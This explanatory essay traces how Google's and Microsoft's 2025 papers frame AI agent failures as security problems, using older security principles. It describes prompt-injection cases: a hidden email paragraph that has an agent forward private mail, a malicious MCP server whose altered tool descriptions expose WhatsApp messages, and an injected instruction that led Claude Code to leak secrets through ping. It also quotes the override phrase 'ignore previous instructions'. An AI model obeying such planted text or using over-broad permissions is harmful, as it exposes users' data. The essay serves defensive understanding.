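# How Google and Microsoft framed AI agent safety as a security problem in 2025

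## AI agents and the security terms used to describe their failures

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through tools, with some independence from its user. A tool is a function that the agent's software lets the model call, such as sending an email or querying a database. Without tools, as Granados observes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026), the user has to act on the model's suggestions by opening the calendar and sending the email. With tools, the model's output takes effect directly, so a mistake or a deception that would otherwise have produced only a bad paragraph can delete a file or send a message to the wrong person.

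Microsoft and Google, which both build AI agents, each published a paper in spring 2025 on how agents fail. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025), which Microsoft released on 24 April, sorts agent failures into security failures and safety failures. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, wrote it for engineers who build agents, security and safety specialists who test them before launch, and people who manage governance and risk in large organisations. Microsoft revised the list in June 2026 in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025), published in May 2025, addresses executives and developers of agent products. It sets out two main risks, three principles and the defences Google uses. Both papers are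 vendors' accounts of their own practice, not outside audits.

Definitions of "agent" vary. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to do goal-directed tasks for a user. Bryan and colleagues started from a World Economic Forum definition broad enough to include a thermostat, then listed five abilities of which most agents have some or all: acting autonomously, observing an environment, changing it, remembering, and working with other agents.

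### From a request to an action

Suppose someone asks an email agent to summarise the morning's messages. The agent's language model only produces a likely continuation of the text it is given, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It has no connection to the mailbox. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does everything else.

The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's system instructions, which state the agent's purpose and limits; the user's request; a list of tools, each with a name, description and parameters; and any relevant entry from the agent's memory, such as a note that the user wants to see messages from her landlord first. Some agents also search a store of documents and add the closest matches to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives all of this as a single text.

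The prompt contains no email yet, so the model first outputs a short structured request that names a tool and its arguments, in this case to list the messages received since midnight. The harness recognises the format, runs the function with the user's credentials, and adds the result to the prompt. The model then runs again on the longer prompt and might request the full body of six of the twelve messages, which the harness fetches and adds in the same way. On the next pass the model writes the summary. The harness finds no tool request in this output, so it treats the text as final and passes it to the application, which formats it for the screen.

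Díaz and colleagues call this cycle a "reasoning loop". Programmers don't set in advance how many passes it will take or which tools the model will request. If a message proposes moving a meeting, for example, the model may check the calendar and draft a reply. The agent is useful largely because no programmer had to foresee that sequence, but this also makes it hard to predict. A language model plans probabilistically, so the same request can lead to different steps on different days, and an error on one pass becomes part of the text the model works from on the next.

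Displaying the summary can also leak private data. If the summary contains an image's web address with a line of private email embedded in it, an application that loads the image without checking the address will send that line to whoever runs the website.

### Connecting outside tools

Developers at first had to write a separate connector for every mailbox, calendar or database they wanted a model to reach. In November 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard to replace these connectors. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the company's announcement, credits MCP to David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic compares MCP to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same type of plug.

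A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, which offers a list of tools. The agent's application contains an MCP client. When the model requests a tool, the client sends the request to the server as a standard message. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the harness adds to the prompt. The message is small, and the example in the project's July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains little more than the method (call a tool), the tool's name ("search") and one argument ("otters"). According to the same post, the main MCP software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

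The first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), made tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one. It recommended, but did not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed the protocol in May 2026, and the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a de facto standard that had spread faster than its security model developed. Many implementations omitted authentication. A server that a user had approved could often change what its tools did without asking for approval again.

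The July 2026 release tightened the rules on authorisation and changed how a tool pauses mid-call to ask the user to confirm. Previously, the server had to hold a connection open while it waited. Now the server returns the question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company that had found the older method hard to support, plans to use the new one before running a query that would delete data. Developers still have to decide which tools should pause.

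### Prompt injection

Suppose one of the morning's messages comes from a stranger and contains a paragraph, invisible on the screen, that instructs the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to an outside address. The Frontier Model Forum uses this as its standard example. The harness adds the stranger's text to the prompt along with the other messages. If the model then outputs a search for messages about passwords, followed by a request to send the results, the harness will run both. Both are correctly formatted and carry the user's credentials, so to the mail server they appear to come from the user.

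Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types it into the system. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, enter "debug mode" and reveal its hidden rules. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the text in something the agent will later read, such as a web page, a document or an email. Microsoft calls this cross-domain prompt injection, or XPIA. The indirect form is more serious for an agent with a mailbox, because an attacker who sends an email can use the victim's access without having an account on the system, while one who types into a chat window usually gets only the access that the window offers.

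A similar problem arose with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. If a website pastes what a visitor typed into a database command, a visitor who types a fragment of a command can read or change the whole database. Parameterised queries fixed this by having the website send the command with a placeholder and supply the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as part of the command.

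David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email reach the model as one sequence. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends, or train the model to give the developer's instructions more weight than text inside a document. Both measures make attacks harder, but the markers are also tokens, and training makes the model likely, not certain, to treat them as boundaries. Filters that search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" work less well, because an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways.

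Better markers would not remove a further difficulty, which is that users often want an agent to act on what an email asks. A user might reasonably say "Deal with the requests in Anna's message", which deliberately turns the message's contents into instructions. Whether a sentence counts as data depends on what the user meant, and the model has to infer that from the same text that an attacker can add to.

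David C concludes that developers may never fully stop prompt injection the way they did SQL injection. His argument concerns models as they now work and does not rule out a future design that carries instructions through a separate channel. Díaz and colleagues likewise limit their statement to current architectures. The British agency, Google and Microsoft agree about the current situation, and Bryan and colleagues rank indirect injection as potentially the most significant failure for agents.

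Each pass through an agent's loop that brings in new content gives an attacker another opening, and an agent that stores an injected sentence in memory as a "fact" may act on it weeks later, in an unrelated task. The tool descriptions that a server supplies also go into the prompt. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one after its second use. A later draft of the MCP specification requires client software to treat a server's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

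### Describing the damage and choosing the defence

Security engineers classify damage by three properties that a system should keep. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can obtain it, and the forwarded messages violate it. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or the system's behaviour without authority. An attacker who plants a false note in the agent's memory breaks integrity even if nothing leaks. Microsoft's example of a security failure, one that lets an attacker change what the system is trying to do, is also a failure of integrity. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. An email that sent the agent into an endless series of searches would make it unavailable to the user.

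These properties describe outcomes, whatever the cause. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, a user asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update", and the agent picks the wrong Mike. The mistake harms confidentiality just as an attack would.

A threat model, by contrast, starts from the attacker. It describes what a system must protect, who might attack it, and how. The inbox agent's threat model must protect the contents of the mailbox and the power to send mail in the user's name. Anyone who knows the address is a possible attacker, and the routes of attack include message text, attachments, tool descriptions and memory. This threat model does not cover the agent choosing the wrong Mike, because that mistake involves no attacker.

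Engineers look for trust boundaries, the points where information or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, and where the system should check them. Email from strangers crosses such a boundary. This causes little trouble in an ordinary mail program, which only displays the message. In an agent, the message enters the prompt and mixes with the developer's instructions, and no reliable check is possible inside the model. Software can next inspect something definite when the model requests a tool, because the request has a name and arguments that a program can compare with a rule.

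A check of that kind is a deterministic control, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances. If the software permits outgoing mail only to a list of approved addresses, no wording in the stranger's email will change the list. Google uses the term policy engine for software outside the model that allows or blocks each action before it runs, or asks the user to decide. A probabilistic control lowers the odds that an attack succeeds. Examples are a classifier that checks incoming text for signs of injection and training that teaches the model to ignore planted instructions.

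The difference matters most when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a classifier catches 99 per cent of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends a hundred has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attackers can do better by studying which attempts fail.

Deterministic controls instead make agents less useful. The Frontier Model Forum uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together make an agent dangerous: reading private data, reading content from untrusted sources, and communicating with the outside. Removing any one of them stops the inbox attack, for instance by letting the agent read mail only from known senders. David C passes on a stricter rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than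 that person. A summariser can still work under this rule, because the harness can fetch the messages and give the model no tools while it reads them, but an agent whose job is to answer strangers and book meetings with them cannot.

Simple rules also miss context. As Díaz and colleagues point out, sending an email after reading a document may be what the user wanted or may be theft, and a fixed rule cannot easily distinguish the two. Checking tool requests also doesn't catch an attack that makes none. If the stranger's message leads the agent to write in its summary that the landlord has a new bank account, a policy engine has no action to block, and the user may send the rent to a thief herself.

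Developers often fill these gaps by making the agent stop and ask the user. This step is only partly deterministic, because the software always asks but the answer comes from a person who may be relying on the agent's own account of what is happening. The Frontier Model Forum adds that some users click through these requests without reading them, which leaves an "illusion of oversight".

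## The software security traditions behind the two papers

Most of the controls in the two papers come from work on shared computers in the 1970s. Earlier machines usually served one person at a time, so operators could isolate each job and protect it according to its contents. Time-sharing systems put several users' programs and data in the same memory and relied on the operating system to keep them apart.

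### Anderson's reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted to keep secret files on computers that people without clearance would also use, so it commissioned a study of the risks. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel of specialists, found that commercial systems gave some protection against accidents but almost none against deliberate attacks by users. Operating systems had more than 100,000 instructions, and most of that code had unrestricted access to memory. An attacker needed only one exploitable mistake, and nobody could check the whole system for them.

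Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a running program to reach a file, a device or another program. It compares the attempt with a record of what the program's user may do, including whether the user may change a file or only read it. The hardware and software that carry out the checks had to be tamper-proof, run on every access (including the operating system's own) and be small enough for people to analyse and test, so Anderson wanted to gather them into a "security kernel".

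The reference monitor's checks applied to any program running on a user's behalf, and Anderson thought it didn't matter whether the user had written the program. An AI agent is such a program. A reference monitor would stop an email agent from opening a colleague's mailbox, but it would let the agent forward the user's own mail to a thief, because the user has permission to forward her mail and the monitor has no record of what she wants done.

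### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Anderson's panel recommended building a prototype on Multics, an early time-sharing system whose designers put significant effort into security. In 1974 Jerome Saltzer published five design principles drawn from Multics, as *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts. The next year Saltzer and Schroeder extended the list to eight in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They offered principles because nobody had a complete method for building a large system without flaws, and test attacks on many general-purpose systems had all succeeded.

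The best known of the eight is least privilege, which gives every program and user only the access their job requires. In their paper's example, an airline reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers he can name, but can't see the full passenger list, which the clerk at the boarding gate needs. Complete mediation restates Anderson's second condition, that the system check every access to every object, and adds that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless there is a reason to grant it, because people soon notice when access is wrongly refused but may never notice when it is wrongly granted.

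Two of the principles keep the protection mechanism small. Designers should make it simple enough to inspect line by line, and users should share as little of it as possible, because anything they share can carry information between them. The mechanism shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. Where feasible, it should require two keys, as a bank's safe-deposit box does, so that no single accident or deception can open it. It should also be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

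Saltzer and Schroeder also passed on a classification, which they credit to Anderson among others, that divides security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. These correspond to the confidentiality, integrity and availability by which Microsoft defined a security failure fifty years later. Saltzer and Schroeder excluded from "protection" any feature useful only for preventing mistakes, and warned against claiming that a system with many such features was secure. The exclusion makes sense against an adversary, who will bypass such features. It also made accidents a marginal concern, with the important exception of least privilege, a principle they justified primarily because it limits the damage from "an accident or error".

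### Hardy's confused deputy

A program can pass every access check and still do harm on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed, about an incident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about the programs it translated and wrote them to the file (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.

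The same directory held (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing information. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The code that wrote the debugging file was correct until the staff added the licence, and Hardy explains why several repairs fail. The compiler can't refuse files in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse everything in SYSX, because some users have legitimate access to that directory. Refusing only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities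 to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's permission to write the debugging file and its own licence to write the statistics, but no way to state which one it was using. His remedy was a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use its own capability only for the statistics. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Hardy worked for Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built on capabilities, so he had a stake in this conclusion, but his diagnosis doesn't depend on the product.

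An email agent that follows instructions in a stranger's message is also a confused deputy. But the compiler received the user's file name separately from its own, so a programmer could attach a different capability to each. An agent's prompt mixes the owner's words with the stranger's, and ordinary code can't determine which of them led the model to call a tool.

### From STRIDE to Microsoft's AI Red Team

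Microsoft's own tradition began with a checklist. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, asked every product team to look for security threats during design, using six categories with the initials STRIDE. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* pairs the categories with properties that a secure system should have. An email agent offers an example of each:

| Threat | Property at risk | Example in an email agent |
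|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger forges the landlord's address |
| Tampering | Integrity | A message plants a false note in the agent's memory |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (nobody can act and later deny it) | The logs can't show whether the user asked for an email the agent sent |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The agent forwards private messages to an outsider |
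| Denial of service | Availability | A message sends the agent into endless searches |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Someone who could only send mail to the user can now read her mailbox |

*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes how the company turned the list into a procedure that non-experts could follow. Engineers draw a diagram of how data moves through a product, then work through the STRIDE threats for each element. Microsoft had previously asked teams to brainstorm, and found that they did better with some structure. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* notes that the categories overlap, because an attacker who gains extra privileges can use them to tamper with data. This overlap is a weakness in a classification, but it matters less when the categories are used to find threats. Each category also points to a set of known fixes.

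Microsoft gave security a higher priority after 2001, when the CodeRed and Nimda worms hit its products and led some customers to reconsider using its web server. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent all employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", telling them to fix security problems when they had to choose between that and adding features. He cited changes to the Outlook email program as a good example. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) complained that Microsoft had needed years of public humiliation to stop malicious programs in emails from launching automatically. Email agents bring this problem back, because they can act on a message before the recipient has read it.

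Microsoft held a Windows Security Push in February and March 2002. Security engineer Michael Howard wrote in CODE Magazine's *Threat Modeling* that the company no longer considered a product's design complete without a threat model. Microsoft turned such practices into the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) in 2004, according to its *Sharing Security for Developers Industrywide* (2008). *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the SDL as a process for software that must withstand malicious attack. Teams write threat models during design, scan the code automatically while they write it, and then review and test it in a concentrated push. Lipner adds that a separate team must carry out a final security review before release. The older principles were also part of this tradition, and the bibliography of *Security Development Lifecycle*,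 O'Reilly's book on the process, lists Saltzer and Schroeder's paper.

Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) reports that the company later added material on AI and machine learning to the SDL. Its AI Red Team had already published a list of the ways machine-learning systems fail in 2019. In 2020 Microsoft, the US non-profit research organisation MITRE and eleven other organisations produced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on such systems. This became MITRE ATLAS, a companion to MITRE's widely used ATT&CK catalogue of conventional attacks. Both divide an attack into tactics, such as reconnaissance, and the techniques used to carry them out, such as scanning a network. ATLAS adds techniques for attacking the model, including prompt injection. Microsoft presented the 2025 taxonomy as the next step in this work, for engineers to use alongside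 the SDL and threat modelling.

Microsoft's testers had meanwhile learned how far older security methods applied to AI products. The company's AI Red Team, set up in 2018, had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a video-processing service that didn't involve its AI model. The service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component, and a specially made file could make it send requests to internal systems that the attacker couldn't reach. Like Hardy's compiler, the server used its own access on behalf of an outsider. The developers fixed the flaw in the ordinary way, by updating FFmpeg and cutting it off from the network.

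Another operation combined old and new techniques. The testers used handwritten prompt injections in a language that is rare in training data to discover internal Python functions. A second handwritten injection, hidden in content the system read, led it to write a script that ran those functions, and the testers then ran the script to extract private user data.

Unlike Anderson's malicious user, the "actor" in Bullwinkel and colleagues' framework can be an ordinary person who triggers a failure by accident. They criticise most AI safety research for assuming an attacker. Their examples of harm without an attacker mainly concern what a system says or shows, such as a chatbot's reply to someone in distress. For security, they advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output.

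### Google's engineering tradition

Google's paper gives less history. Díaz and colleagues name two predecessors, the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) and *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a book that Google engineers published in 2020. They cite the book for defence in depth, which means layering protections so that an attacker who gets past one still faces another. Google introduced SAIF in June 2023 to extend to AI systems the practices it already applied to ordinary software, such as reviewing code, testing it and controlling where its components come from.

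The approach in Google's paper closely resembles BeyondCorp, the access system Google developed after attackers broke into its corporate network in 2009, though the paper doesn't mention it. BeyondCorp gives no special trust to connections from inside a Google office and decides on each request based on who is asking and from what device. Díaz and colleagues likewise want agents to have their own verifiable identities and software to check each action when the agent attempts it.

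Christoph Kern, one of the three authors on Google's agent paper, had worked for years on making common security errors hard to write. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection only if every programmer remembers to use them. In the approach that Kern developed with colleagues at Google, the database library accepts commands only as a special type of text, which programmers can build from words in their own source code but not from text a visitor typed. A programmer who forgets the rule gets an error before the program runs. Google's agent paper also favours rules that software can enforce, and makes the policy engine its first layer of defence. But no programming language has a type for a trustworthy sentence inside a prompt, so Kern's method can protect the code around the model but not how the model interprets a prompt.

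### The 2025 controls and their ancestors

Google's policy engine is a reference monitor for an agent's actions. It sits outside the model and intercepts each action, and Díaz and colleagues describe its enforcement as testable and auditable. These features closely match Anderson's three conditions. The third, verifiability, is the hardest to meet. Díaz and colleagues concede that writing policies for a vast range of possible actions is complex and difficult to scale, so even a small, simple engine may depend on a set of policies too large for anyone to check completely.

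Asking the user to confirm a risky action resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's example of a bank box that takes two keys to open. The two keys protect the box because different people hold them. If the user approves a payment based on the agent's description of it, an attacker who has misled the agent may control both the request and the approval. Some users click through such requests without reading them, which shows why Saltzer and Schroeder also made ease of use a principle.

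Google wants an agent's actions to be observable and relies largely on logging to achieve this, which continues the old practice of auditing. Saltzer and Schroeder called one form of auditing "compromise recording" and gave the example of a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get the papers only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner knows to change any plan they contained. Few computer systems relied on this in 1975, because a clever intruder could erase the evidence. Díaz and colleagues call for secure, centralised logs that record the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs, and ideally the steps of its reasoning. Logs help people investigate and repair, but they can't retrieve a leaked document, and Díaz and colleagues say the damage from disclosure is often irreversible.

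Reasoning-based defences also have a precedent in what Saltzer and Schroeder called the "work factor", a comparison of the effort needed to defeat a protection with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password allows 456,976 combinations, enough to discourage someone typing guesses by hand, but a computer that tries a million a second would exhaust them in less than half a second. Injection classifiers and training against attacks follow the same principle, since Google claims only that they make attacks harder and more expensive. Anyone can calculate the strength of the password, but the effort needed to beat a classifier can only be estimated from tests.

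### What the older work did not cover

Attackers were getting computers to treat data as instructions long before language models. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more input into memory than it has set aside space for, and the excess can overwrite the information that determines what the processor runs next. An attacker who chooses the input carefully can then run their own code. Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that prompt injection will follow the same course as these attacks, which defenders have largely contained since the early 2000s but haven't eliminated.

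The comparison is a better argument for layered defence than for hoping for a similar fix. Compilers helped contain buffer overflows by adding checks to the programs they produced, and processors helped by treating some areas of memory as data that must never run. That restriction does little harm because a processor has no need to run the contents of a web form as code, whereas a language model does need to interpret the contents of an email. Anderson worried about a "trap door", a hidden flaw that someone had planted in a program so that a particular string of characters would open it. Nobody has to plant one in a language model, because it can already follow written instructions, and developers want it to. None of the older designs had to rely on a component that takes instructions from the data it processes.

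The case that Google's use of permissions that change is new is weaker, though it partly holds. Díaz and colleagues say that limited powers extend traditional least privilege, because an agent's permissions should follow its purpose and the user's current intent "rather than just being statically minimized". For example, an agent helping with creative writing shouldn't be able to delete files. But least privilege already referred to the access needed "to complete the job", and Saltzer and Schroeder knew that jobs change. They called changing permissions while a system runs "a severe complication". They explained that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could read a file, one must check whether he has access, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on.

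In their systems, however, a person or program changed permissions by explicit request. An agent's software would have to work out the right permissions from a sentence such as "help me sort out my files", which may or may not mean deleting some. If the model does this, an attacker who misleads it can widen the agent's permissions. Ordinary software is harder to mislead, but someone has to specify in advance which permissions each kind of task gets. In either case, Díaz and colleagues require that an agent never raise its own privileges beyond what someone has explicitly authorised beforehand.

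## Google's May 2025 paper: two risks and three principles

In Google's paper, Díaz and colleagues begin with a simple model of how an agent works, tracing a request through six stages and naming a weakness at each. They group the resulting harms under two risks and propose three principles for containing them. They present the 17-page paper as an introduction and promise a longer technical one. The principles describe how Google thinks agents should work. Díaz and colleagues call the framework "aspirational" in the abstract, and they report no tests of how far the company's own products comply.

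### A weakness at each stage

An agent first takes in what the user types or says, along with other material such as recent documents, the state of an application or a sensor reading. Its software has to tell the user's commands from everything else, and an error here allows prompt injection. Díaz and colleagues also ask whether the agent acts unsupervised. An email agent has the same weakness whether or not its owner is watching, but if it answers messages overnight, nobody will notice a strange reply until morning.

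The second stage is assembling the prompt, and Díaz and colleagues advise developers to mark its parts clearly and keep an unambiguous distinction between them. Simon Willison, who coined the term "lethal trifecta", objected in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025) that nobody can separate the parts unambiguously in current models, so the advice implies a solution that doesn't exist. Díaz and colleagues concede this a few lines later, when they discuss planning. But they also suggest that developers ask whether their agent can "clearly distinguish" trusted from untrusted input, and a developer who has added markers to the prompt might well answer yes.

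The third stage is planning, where an error or an injected instruction can carry over from one pass to the next. Díaz and colleagues ask whether the agent can request clarification and whether anything limits the length or complexity of its plans. A length limit is useful because software can enforce it by counting steps, without analyzing what they do.

A bad plan takes effect in the fourth stage, tool use. Each tool gives the agent another power, and the paper's examples include deleting files, making purchases and adjusting the settings on medical devices. Tools from outside suppliers can also have deceptive descriptions, as in the demonstration that exposed a user's WhatsApp messages.

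An agent's memory can carry an injected instruction into later tasks, so Díaz and colleagues want strict isolation between users, and potentially between different contexts for the same user. If contexts were isolated, a note that an agent saved while sorting someone's shopping receipts would not affect how it handles their work email.

The last stage is rendering, when the application formats the agent's output for the screen. Besides the image address that leaks data, the paper warns of cross-site scripting, an old attack in which a website displays text containing code and the visitor's browser runs it as though the site had written it. An attacker who can influence an agent's answer may be able to plant such code in it. Web developers already know to defend against this by neutralising anything in the text that a browser could run.

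### Rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure

Díaz and colleagues define rogue actions as "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating" behaviour by an agent. Prompt injection is a key cause, but the definition doesn't require an attacker. When the agent sends the project update to the wrong Mike, there is no planted instruction for an injection classifier to detect. Every access check would also pass, because the user has permission to read the update and to write to both men. The agent could avoid the mistake by asking which Mike she meant, or the application could show her the full address before sending.

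In the paper's other example of an accident, an agent may misunderstand what a button or form on a website does and buy something by mistake while trying to carry out a reasonable plan. Díaz and colleagues observe that the damage from any rogue action grows with what the agent is authorised to do, whatever the cause. A spending limit, for instance, caps the loss at the same amount whether the agent misread a button or followed an injected instruction.

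Google's later guidance still counts accidents as rogue actions. Its *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a checklist for security practitioners, defines a rogue action as one that doesn't match the user's intent, either accidentally, through a hallucination or reasoning error, or maliciously, through indirect prompt injection. This definition is clearer about causes than the 2025 paper's, but it leaves out policy violations that the user intends, such as having an agent break her employer's rules, which the paper's definition covers.

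The second risk, sensitive data disclosure, is the release of private information to someone with no right to it. An attacker can make the agent visit a web address that contains the data, or put a secret in a commit message (the note a programmer attaches to a code change). The agent's written answer can also leak data if the application displays it carelessly. Chuvakin (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Google Cloud's newsletter for security executives, adds a case that needs no planted text. An agent keeps customer records it retrieved to write a report, and a malicious user later extracts them with a follow-up question.

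The two risks overlap because rogue actions describe what an agent does and disclosure describes a result. Díaz and colleagues list an agent emailing the wrong Mike under rogue actions, although the harm is a disclosure. The overlap doesn't matter to an engineer looking for things that can go wrong, but anyone counting incidents by type would need a rule for such cases, and the paper doesn't give one.

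Google pays outside researchers for a narrower set of problems than its definition of rogue actions covers. In October 2025 it announced a reward programme for flaws in its AI products that pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in its main products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes the top category as requiring "a clear security impact". Problems of alignment, the match between what an AI system does and what people want of it, are out of scope. SecurityWeek reports that prompt injection is excluded, while TechRadar lists it among the vulnerabilities covered. They could both be right if the programme pays for what an injection does to a victim but not for the injection alone.

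The categories that SecurityWeek lists are all attacks, so someone who reported that an agent had emailed the wrong Mike would not qualify for a reward. That limit is sensible because an outsider can demonstrate an attack but can't easily prove that an agent misjudged what its owner meant. Google has to find such errors in other ways, such as its own testing and user feedback.

### Permissions that change with the task

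The first of the three principles is that an agent must have well-defined human controllers. The second limits its powers, and the third makes its actions and planning observable. Díaz and colleagues match each principle with a type of control and the infrastructure it needs:

| Principle | Controls | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Human controllers | Agent user controls | Distinct agent identities, ways for users to consent, secure inputs |
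| Limited powers | Agent permissions | Authentication, authorisation and auditing adapted to agents; credentials limited in scope; sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment) |
| Observable actions | Agent observability | Secure central logs, tools whose effects are clearly described, transparent user interfaces |

The second principle limits an agent's powers according to its purpose and the risk its user will accept. A research agent, for instance, shouldn't be able to change financial accounts. A general-purpose agent has no single purpose to limit it, so the software must narrow its powers for each query. Díaz and colleagues argue that ordinary least privilege isn't enough because agents work in a potentially unlimited environment and make reasoning errors.

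Suppose the owner of the email agent lets it read, draft, send and delete messages. The second principle requires software to limit the agent to those four permissions. When she asks for a summary of the morning's mail, only the permission to read needs to be active. If a stranger's message then misleads the model into requesting a forward, the software blocks it because sending isn't part of the job. The agent can't grant itself the missing permission because it is banned from raising its own privileges. The owner can also see which permissions she has granted and revoke them. The protection is weaker if she tells the agent to deal with the requests in Anna's message, because the agent may then need permission to send, which an injected instruction could use.

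Google's paper suggests OAuth tokens as one way to do this. OAuth is a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The token specifies what the application may do, and the account holder can cancel it.

Agents often have much more access than their tasks require. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that connects to GitHub, a service where programmers store code, with an older type of token. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. The paper also cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 per cent of cases. An agent would therefore often end up with too much access if its software relied on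 the model to pick the least powerful tool.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), whose contributors include Google researchers, examined 11 real attacks on agents. Its summary lists violations of least privilege in six of them, and it mentions another when discussing a seventh attack, against ChatGPT's memory. In one attack, an instruction hidden in a code file directed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys from a settings file. Claude Code required a person's approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly let `ping` run without it. The command looks up a computer's name on the network, then checks whether that computer responds. The attacker had the agent put a secret into the name, so looking it up sent the secret to the attacker. The developers had approved `ping` in general, but a rule based on the task could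 have limited which computers the agent could contact or left the command out.

Such a rule needs something to decide what the task requires, and Willison found it "hard to imagine how it can work well in practice". The only method he could think of was to add more AI, which a prompt injection could also mislead.

His worry applies less to a task that the user states completely at the start. Software can work out the permissions from her words before the agent reads any email or web page, so an attacker's text can't influence the choice. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) reports that this is feasible. Its system chooses the permissions when it assigns the task and withholds all other credentials. The paper concludes that this protection shouldn't weaken as models become more capable, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't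 have. That is true of the credentials the system withholds, but the system may still grant the wrong ones.

Setting an agent's permissions is harder in a conversation, where each request may need different ones. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, imagine a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another code-hosting service, that the work is done. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. By now the agent's prompt may contain text that strangers wrote on the page, so a model that reads the prompt to work out the new permissions might follow an instruction planted there. Clearing the prompt and starting again would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. The paper treats updating permissions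 safely as an open research problem and suggests writing them in a formal language, so that a program can calculate how each change affects the agent's overall power.

Another approach is to predict what the user would allow. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that learns from a user's earlier choices and those of similar users. It was right 94.4 per cent of the time when its confidence was high, but only 66.9 per cent of the time for users whose history it didn't have. An error rate of about one in three is too high for a system that grants access by itself. Even a perfect predictor could grant too much access, since people may approve more than a task needs, as they often did in the study.

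### Actions that people can inspect

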